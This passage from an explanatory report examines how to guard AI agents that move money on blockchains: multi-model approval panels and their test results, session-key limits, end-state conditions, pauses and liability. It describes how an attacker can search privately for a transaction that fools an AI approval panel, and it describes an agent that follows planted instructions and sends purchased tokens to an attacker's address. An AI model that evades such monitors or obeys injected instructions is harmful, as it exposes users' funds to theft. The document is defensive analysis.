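If the calibration has expired, He and Yu would either raise the quorum to N − f or send the decision to people. The higher quorum is a weak fallback after a model update, because the new e is unknown and could be large enough to defeat any quorum. People also make mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports that participants shown a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests from AI agents (55.0%). The best of the four displays reduced this to 29 of 120 (24.2%), mainly by giving participants more information. It also reduced approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

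### How many cases a small risk requires

The calibration with 500 cases cannot support a claim that wrong approvals are very rare. Suppose that a panel never approves a bad transaction in n independent test cases. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a perfect result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

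*0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

*n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956*

The builder therefore needs to test the approvers on about 30,000 bad transactions without one wrong approval. If they wrongly approve one, the requirement rises to about 47,000. A perfect result on 500 bad transactions supports only the claim that the wrong-approval rate is below about 0.6%.

Collecting that many cases from ordinary use is impractical. At 10 bad proposals a day, it would take more than eight years, but the calibration expires after 30 days. Those 30 days would yield about 300 bad proposals, enough to show at best that the rate is below 1%.

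Generating cases from templates is faster, but the cases may not be independent. If a program produces 30,000 swaps by changing the amounts in 12 templates, a panel that recognises the 12 patterns will judge every swap correctly. Its perfect score would be weak evidence that it could judge a thirteenth pattern. Labelling 30,000 transactions by hand would also take 1,500 hours at three minutes each, although code can label many cases in which somebody has deliberately introduced an error.

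### When an attacker chooses the cases

Suppose the panel approves an average of 1 in 10,000 of the bad transactions that agents normally produce. An attacker with access to the same models and prompts can privately test variations of a bad transaction and submit only one that fools the panel. If each variation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 30,000 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

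The measured average was correct, but only for transactions that nobody had chosen for their ability to deceive the panel. Real attackers can deceive the panel more often than random attempts would, because they learn from each failure.

Testing with planted instructions, false documents and traps for particular models makes a calibration more realistic, but it covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. He and Yu say that the bound would have to hold for every case the attacker can choose. Alternatively, the builder can treat any approver that an attacker might influence as Byzantine. If this raises f from 1 to 2, the mixed panel of seven no longer works, because five approvals are needed and the builder can count on only four. A panel of nine with the same e and u works only with a quorum of six.

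Keeping the prompts secret and limiting resubmissions can slow the attacker's search, but the builder still has no value of e that holds against every attack. The builder does not need one for a requirement that code can test, such as the minimum payout.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

The most detailed published test of an AI approval panel is in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026), which describes a system for approving changes to cloud infrastructure, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. He and Yu, who also derived the quorum conditions, published it before *The Honest Quorum Problem*.

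An agent submits a proposed change together with the observations and tool results behind it. The system then scores the possible harm:

*basic score = the largest of (share of systems affected × privilege needed), irreversibility and data sensitivity*

Irreversibility and data sensitivity each have an adjustable weight, and missing or outdated evidence raises the final score. The score is based on the largest item instead of an average, so a low score for data sensitivity cannot offset an irreversible deletion.

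The score determines whether two, four or seven approvers examine the change. A fixed procedure selects them from a register based on their expertise, their model families and how often pairs of them have failed together. Each approver has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and works in an isolated environment where it cannot carry out the change.

Each approval is weighted by the approver's authority and its record of being right when confident. The weighted total has to reach a threshold that rises with the possible harm, and a confident rejection from a critical role blocks the change. A separate execution program repeats the selection of approvers and verifies their signatures before it acts, so nobody can substitute approvers who are more likely to agree.

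He and Yu built 500 scenarios from templates: 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 for calibration and held out the rest. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe held-out scenarios, each run five times, for a total of 1,850 trials.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
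| Panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is two of 600 unsafe trials. The panel of copies of one model did no better than an agent reviewing its own work, which fits the evidence that copies make the same mistakes.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of mixing models. The single-model panel used copies of a small, fast model, while the full system could also use two leading general-purpose models and one specialised in code. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using stronger models. The experiment also did not test the obvious alternative of having a single strong model review another agent's proposal with the same evidence. The fixed rules were also at a disadvantage because they were applied only to the structured request, not the evidence.

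He and Yu also removed or changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| No weighting by confidence | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| One model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |

Giving approvers specific roles made a large difference, perhaps because the roles specified what to look for. For a builder, adding roles is also cheaper than adding another model provider. Vetoes prevented many wrong approvals and caused few extra refusals.

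In a separate stress test, He and Yu resampled the votes to make errors coincide more often. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with unrelated errors to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at a correlation of 1. The system's advantage therefore depends on how much its approvers' mistakes differ. That difference would have to be measured again for ledger transactions.

The sample is too small to establish a rate as low as 0.3%. Five runs of the same scenario don't count as five independent scenarios, and even a perfect result on 120 independent unsafe scenarios would support only the claim that the rate is below about 2.5%. He and Yu report a 95% interval of 0.0% to 0.8%, but they got it by resampling the same scenarios, so it cannot account for kinds of failure that never appeared in them. They also wrote the templates and checked the labels themselves.

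The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds with two approvers to 4.12 seconds with seven. The average cost per decision ranged from about half a cent to 8 cents. At 8 cents, 30,000 test decisions would cost $2,400, so model fees are a minor obstacle both to a larger calibration and to an attacker's private search.

The scenarios concern cloud systems, and He and Yu list financial transactions among the areas they did not test. On a ledger, the builder would have to make the score depend on the amount, because most payments there are irreversible. If irreversibility has its full weight, even a payment of 5 USDC gets the highest possible score and goes to seven approvers. The four-second delay also matters more for a swap than for a firewall setting. It is a third of an Ethereum slot, and the price may change while the approvers deliberate, so the gate should read the price and simulate the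 swap again after the vote.

No independent test of Semantic Quorum Assurance appears to have been published by early December 2026. Li and Hai's independent experiment supports choosing a quorum from measured errors and costs, but they did not test this system or the three quorum conditions. He and Yu say they plan to release their scenarios, prompts and code. Another team could then add the missing comparison with a single strong reviewer and replace the cloud scenarios with ledger transactions.

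## Enforcing limits at execution and recovering from mistakes

Even a panel with a well-chosen quorum will approve some bad transactions. Limits that the ledger enforces during execution can block some of these and reduce the loss from others, because they apply regardless of what the approvers decided. Gong recommends placing hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of permitted assets, as close to the wallet as possible. Software outside the ledger will often still handle questions that take judgment, such as whether a permitted recipient is suitable.

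### Session keys

Whoever holds an account's main private key has full control of the account. Algithami compares this key to a bearer asset, because the key lacks the built-in restrictions of a web service's login credentials. The user can instead give the agent a session key, a second key with limited powers. The account must then be a smart contract that stores the limits and checks anything signed with the session key against them.

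*Valid Signature, Wrong Intent* (Antoine, 2026) describes a typical policy that sets which contracts the key may call, which of their functions it may use, how much it may spend, and when it expires. For the swap, the user could allow the approval function of the USDC contract and the swap function of one exchange, with a cap of 1,500 USDC a day and an expiry after ten minutes.

The swap with a minimum of 0.48 WETH passes all four limits. It calls a permitted function on a permitted contract, spends exactly 1,500 USDC and arrives in time. The cap would prevent a larger loss, since even a thief with the session key could spend only 1,500 USDC that day. But it doesn't control how much the user receives in return.

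The total amount at risk depends on how long the key works. If the key expires after 30 days instead of ten minutes, the same daily cap of 1,500 USDC allows 45,000 USDC to leave the account. If the counter resets at midnight, an agent can also spend 1,500 USDC at 23:59 and another 1,500 at 00:01.

A policy that limits which functions an agent can call does not automatically limit the arguments it passes to them. Many exchange contracts let the caller name the address that receives the purchased tokens. Antoine describes an agent that follows planted instructions and calls the permitted swap function with an attacker's address, so the policy must also fix the recipient.

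Delegation can also multiply spending caps. If an agent with a limit of $100 a day hires a second agent whose key has its own $100 limit, the two can spend $200 of the principal's money. A single spending counter in the account contract would prevent this if both keys draw on that account.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes smart-contract accounts that check the current state and running totals before they execute anything, so a developer can add a condition such as a minimum market price for a trade. Antoine considers session keys unable to express such conditions, which is true of the four standard limits. Even with an added condition, the account checks it before the trade, when nobody knows the payout.

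### Conditions on the end state

An end-state condition applies to the result. The ledger runs the transaction, compares the new state with the old one, and undoes the changes if the condition fails. The user still pays the network fee. For the swap, three conditions would cover the request:

*WETH after − WETH before ≥ 0.50*

*USDC before − USDC after ≤ 1,500*

*USDC that other contracts may still take from the user = 0*

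The third condition assumes that the user had granted no permissions earlier. The table compares the conditions with the agent's encoded minimum:

| Result of the swap | Encoded minimum of 0.48 | End-state conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 WETH, no permission left | Accepts | Accept |
| 0.485 WETH, no permission left | Accepts | Cancel: 0.015 WETH too little |
| 0.505 WETH, unlimited permission left | Accepts | Cancel: permission remains |
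| 0.475 WETH | Cancels | Not reached |

The second row shows the result in the example pool after another trader's purchase of 60,000 USDC. With the conditions, the user keeps the 1,500 USDC and can try again. However, the conditions do not guarantee the best available price. If the pool would have paid 0.5047 WETH, another trader can still push the payout down to 0.50, which costs the user about 14 USDC at the limit price.

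When the approval and the swap are separate transactions, the agent may already have granted an unlimited permission before the swap. The swap then adds no new permission, so a rule that checks only for an increase will accept it. The wallet can avoid this by running both steps in one transaction or by requiring the remaining permission to be zero.

A wallet contract can enforce most of this today by recording the balances, making the trade and comparing the balances afterwards. It can also read from the USDC contract how much a particular address may spend. But it cannot get a list of every address with permission to spend, so it may miss a permission that the transaction granted to an unknown contract.

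*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to Ethereum that would close this gap. A contract could read the events a transaction produced and its changes to balances, code and stored data. If the contract found a change the user had not allowed, it could cancel everything after the payment step. The proposal is still a draft and depends on another proposal for a new type of transaction.

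The sender would still pay for the computation used by a cancelled transaction. Otherwise, an attacker could fill blocks with computation-heavy transactions designed to fail their own conditions, and the operators who ran them would not be paid.

The draft also explains how such conditions can fail. If a condition reads a price after the trade, the transaction may already have manipulated that price. Forshtat and colleagues therefore recommend fixing reference values when the user signs. In the swap, 0.50 should come from the user's mandate, because an agent that encoded 0.48 in the trade could also put 0.48 in the condition. An attacker can also pad a transaction with tens of thousands of cheap events so that the check runs out of computation. The wallet must treat an unfinished check as failed.

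The proposal doesn't require transactions to include a condition, so the account has to reject any transaction without one. Otherwise, a compromised agent can omit it. An account that required its own logic to stay unchanged would have blocked the Bybit transaction.

Even a complete condition covers only one transaction on one ledger. A permission granted last month can still be used in someone else's transaction, and a bridge transfer finishes on another ledger, where the condition does not run.

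### Rules already in use

Stacks, a ledger connected to Bitcoin, already offers part of this protection. Users can attach post-conditions that state which assets may move and in what amounts, and the transaction aborts if the contract breaks them. Hiro's *Implementing post-conditions* explains that, in the default mode, any transfer the user did not list also makes the transaction fail.

These post-conditions check what an address sends, so they cannot guarantee that the user receives anything, as Hiro warns in its general guide. For an equivalent swap on Stacks, the user could limit the payment to 1,500 units. A developer could also require the exchange to send at least 0.50 of the other token. This would block the 0.485 result but would not check who received the tokens.

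Contract developers can protect all their users with an invariant, a rule that must hold whenever anyone uses the contract. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rules could have stopped real thefts. Two researchers studied each attack for up to eight hours and wrote a rule to block it. The team then added the rule to the contract and replayed the attack on a copy of Ethereum's state at the time.

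One attack, in 2018, exploited a token called BEC, whose contract could pay the same amount to several recipients. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2^255 units. The total, 2^256, is one more than the largest number the field can hold, so it wrapped around to zero. The contract found that the sender could afford zero tokens and credited each recipient with 2^255. The missing rule was short:

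*amount per recipient ≤ largest possible number ÷ number of recipients*

The rules blocked all 28 attacks in the benchmark, but the researchers failed to write a suitable rule for 25 others, so they succeeded in about 53% of the cases they attempted. They also knew how each attack worked, which a developer writing rules beforehand would not. Three automated tools found only 2 of the 28 rules. The attacks caused reported losses of $1.07 billion, but about 97% of that came from two arithmetic overflows in 2018, a type of error that newer versions of Solidity block by default. The replays are good evidence that short rules can stop known attacks, but they do not measure losses prevented in actual use.

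Bobadilla and colleagues also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see what the rules would have disrupted. Only 1.4% behaved differently, but two contracts supplied 93% of the transactions and only four of the changes. In the other contracts, about 19% of transactions changed. Some of the changed transactions were earlier attacks or misuse, but nearly two-thirds of all the changes came from contracts whose new rule was too strict. At Yearn, an investment service, the rule blocked 88 of 93 calls because it did not allow for a maintenance bot. A builder should replay a proposed rule on each contract's own history before enforcing it.

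Some networks can enforce contract rules themselves. Linea, a ledger built on top of Ethereum, uses a system from the company Phylax that lets developers add rules without modifying their contracts. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), the software that orders Linea's transactions tests each one against the rules and drops any that break them. The paper describes this as free of false positives by construction, which is true only in the sense that the software applies each rule exactly. A badly written rule would still block honest users.

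One of their examples is a rule that a single transaction must not make a healthy loan open to liquidation. Applied to price updates, the rule would have blocked the faulty Aave update of 10 March, which exposed loans with enough collateral to liquidation. It would also block correct updates during a real price crash, when a lender most needs them. If developers exempt price updates for that reason, the rule won't prevent an error like Aave's.

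### TIVA: checking mandates on the ledger

TIVA (Trustless Intent Verification for Autonomous Agents), which Acharya proposed in November 2025, combines several of these limits in one wallet contract. The user first signs a credential that names the agent and its general authority. The agent then needs one of two further permissions for each payment.

The first is a mandate that the user signs in advance. The agent attaches it to the payment, and the contract verifies the user's signature and checks the payment against the mandate's terms. In AP2, merchants and payment companies do these checks.

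The second is a standing policy in a contract, such as a limit of 10 USDC a day for cloud services. The user must approve anything above the limit. The contract keeps the running total, so the agent cannot misreport it.

TIVA has two optional additions. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could demonstrate that a payment respects a limit while hiding the limit from the public. Protected hardware could certify that the agent runs the approved code, but neither addition would show that the agent understood the user.

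Acharya's security argument covers attacks such as a stolen agent key or a forged mandate, but leaves a working prototype and measurements of cost, speed and usability to future work. Acharya also acknowledges that an agent can cause harm within its permitted limits. Some terms are hard to enforce because a contract can check which address received a payment, but not whether the money bought cloud services. The design is more convincing for a term like the swap's minimum, which is a number the contract can read.

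### Delays, challenges and human approval

A delay gives people time to catch a mistake that the automated limits missed. The ledger accepts the transaction but executes it only after a set period, during which a designated person can cancel it. That person can block legitimate transactions but cannot take the money, so the role requires relatively little trust.

The right delay depends on how quickly the facts change. The faulty Aave update took effect one block after it arrived. An hour's delay would have left time to notice that the new cap was below the current rate, and it would have done little harm because staking rates move slowly. The swap's mandate lasts only ten minutes, so it would expire before an hour's delay ended.

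During a challenge period, anyone may object to a pending transaction, usually by putting down a deposit that they lose if the objection fails. This lets more people intervene, but somebody has to check the transactions. If 10 of 10,000 transactions are bad, a checker examines 1,000 for each bad one. At one cent per examination, that costs $10, so the reward for a successful challenge has to be more than $10. Somebody also has to decide whether the challenge is right, and if the original approvers do so with the same evidence, they may repeat their mistake.

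Human approval delays only the transactions that software sends to a person, typically those above a threshold amount. The threshold should apply to a running total so that an agent cannot avoid review by splitting a payment. Reviewers also need more information than a conventional approval prompt provides.

### Emergency pauses and freezes

A pause stops further damage from a fault someone has already noticed. Elem and Talmon classify such powers by how much they affect and who can use them. A pause can cover a whole network, one asset, one service, one function of that service, or a single account. A few keyholders, an appointed or elected council, or a general vote can trigger it.

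In a comparison of 705 incidents, the time needed to contain an attack varied with who held the power to intervene. Interventions aimed at one account or function contained attacks at least as successfully as broader ones, and the median response was slightly faster. This suggests that a lending service should be able to stop only liquidations, so that borrowers can still repay their loans.

Pausing a system can leave attackers a way to take funds, as it did in the theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The attackers used Binance's own signing service to move funds and to give a contract they controlled permission to spend from one of the exchange's Ethereum accounts. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the permission still worked because it was already on the ledger. According to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, a summary of the exchange's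 preliminary report, staff had to devise and send separate transactions to revoke it. Transfers began at 20:05 UTC, and the ledger confirmed the last unauthorised one at 23:56. An operator's emergency procedure should therefore revoke session keys and spending permissions as well as stop the agent, and the operator should rehearse it.

The theft affected assets worth about $6.34 billion, of which Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The companies that issue dollar tokens probably froze most of that amount. Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) reports that Tether froze about $1.6 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Holders of these tokens depend on the issuers to use their power to freeze funds fairly.

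Freezing stolen funds is usually quicker than returning them. A few days after the KelpDAO theft, the Security Council of the Arbitrum ledger froze 30,766 ether that the attacker held there. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that in one step the council changed a core contract, moved the ether, and restored the contract. Only a further governance decision can release the ether. A similar vote on 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB tokens from the Binance theft reached quorum only in December, when votes in favour totalled 160.6 million, above the threshold of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

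The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Cost in speed | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| Delay with a right to cancel | Every covered transaction waits | The person who can cancel must pay attention and not obstruct |
| Challenge period | Every covered transaction waits, and disputes take longer | At least one watcher must object, and the judge must be right |
| Human approval | Selected transactions wait for minutes or hours | The reviewer must read carefully |
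| Pause by a few keyholders | None until they use it, then everyone affected waits | The keyholders can stop the service, and so can a thief with their keys |
| Freeze by a token's issuer | None until the issuer uses it | The issuer can block honest holders |
| Pause or release by vote | Often days or weeks before it takes effect | Large holders must not misuse their votes |

For an agent that makes small swaps, end-state conditions and a quick way to revoke its key are usually enough. Delays make more sense for changes to a contract's code or settings, which can put many users' money at risk and rarely need to happen within minutes.

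### The DAO fork

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker found that the contract paid out a departing investor's ether before it reduced their balance. The attacker's contract requested another payment each time it received one, and took about 3.6 million ether. The fund's rules then held the money in a separate contract for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond.

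In July most of the network adopted software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Such a change to the ledger's rules is called a hard fork. A minority kept the original history, and their ledger continues as Ethereum Classic.

Opponents of the fork argued that whatever the code permits is valid. Investors had accepted terms that gave the fund's code priority over any description in words. Users can predict what a program will do, but not whether a majority will later approve of the result. Reversals also favour victims with influence, since nobody will fork a ledger for a user who lost 45 USDC in a swap. Under this view, V(x, s) = 1 for every transaction that passes the mechanical rules.

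Supporters of the fork answered that the contract existed to fund projects chosen by its investors, who had not consented to lose their money through a programming error. They could also argue that a ledger's rules are an agreement among people who choose which software to run. Elem and Talmon similarly conclude from the fork that governance decides how immutable a ledger is when the stakes are high.

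The code-based view accurately describes what nodes enforce, and a builder should assume that nobody will reverse an agent's mistake. It is a less convincing account of what users agree to. In the KelpDAO theft, as the security company OpenZeppelin points out, the contracts performed exactly as written. On the code-based view, the release of 116,500 rsETH was therefore valid, even though nobody had burned any tokens on the other ledger.

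Judging by purpose is harder when other people have relied on the rules. The liquidators of 10 March repaid loans at the price set by Aave's contract. The borrowers can argue that this price defeated the purpose of the cap, and the liquidators can argue that they did what the published rules encouraged. Somebody has to decide between them, and reversing the liquidations would take money from people who may have acted honestly. Invariants reduce such disputes because developers write part of the purpose into the code before anyone relies on it.

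Forks still occur on smaller ledgers. In November 2025 the operators of Berachain halted their ledger and used an emergency fork to trap funds from an attack on the exchange Balancer. Cryptonews' *Berachain’s Emergency Hard Fork Traps Hacker, Freezing Funds From Balancer V2 Exploit* reports that the operator of a trading bot held the money and agreed to return it. Berachain could coordinate a halt, but everyone else who used the ledger had to wait.

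### Who pays for an authorised mistake

Card networks let a customer dispute a payment, and the customer's bank can then recover the money from the merchant's bank. This protects buyers but leaves merchants exposed to false claims for weeks or months. A payment on a public ledger becomes final within minutes, and there is no dispute procedure. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, warns that money an agent sends by mistake is gone. The nearest equivalent to a recall is for a token's issuer to freeze it, but the issuer must agree to do so and act before the recipient exchanges the token for something else.

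Even a conventional payment system may not cover an agent's mistake. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers, but it generally excludes from that category transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. This exclusion may apply to transfers made by an agent if the user gave it access to the account.

US contract law offers some help through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Stern and Greenwood, discusses Section 10 of the Act, which lets an individual undo the effect of an error in an automated transaction if the electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A company cannot remove this right through its terms of service. Stern and Greenwood therefore advise providers to let customers review and correct transactions before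 they become final. A customer who has that chance and does not use it has arguably accepted the result, so who bears the loss may depend on whether the customer was shown a confirmation screen displaying 0.48 WETH.

The section grants this right only for an error that an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent. A company's treasurer could not rely on it, and a court would have to decide whether a mistake by the user's own shopping agent qualifies. The individual also has to report the error promptly and return what they received. In the swap, the other side is a pool with many anonymous investors, so the user has nobody to notify. A claim against the agent's provider would be more practical.

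Another provision applies when both sides have agreed on a security procedure. If one side skips it and it would have caught the error, the other side may be able to undo the transaction. A merchant that agrees to check mandates but doesn't could therefore lose the sale.

Courts may also release someone from a contract because of a mistake about a basic assumption, if the mistake has a serious effect and the person did not accept the risk. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent mentions the Texas conference in its note to the French hotel, the hotel may have had reason to know of the mistake. It is unclear whether users accept the risk of such errors simply by using an agent, and Stern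 and Greenwood describe the practical effect of these rules as largely untested.

Wu concludes that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. Responsibility is harder to enforce when an anonymous developer runs the agent on infrastructure spread across several countries, because a victim may have a valid claim but no one to bring it against.

In the recent incidents, some firms accepted the loss without waiting for a court. Bankr promised full reimbursement in May 2026, and Binance said it had restored 98% of the affected tokens by 3 November. A provider that intends to do the same can use the session key's cap to estimate how much to set aside. If an agent can spend 1,500 USDC a day and the provider needs up to two days to notice a fault and revoke the key, a rolling cap limits the loss to about 3,000 USDC per user. If one fault affects 1,000 users, the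 provider needs about 3 million USDC.
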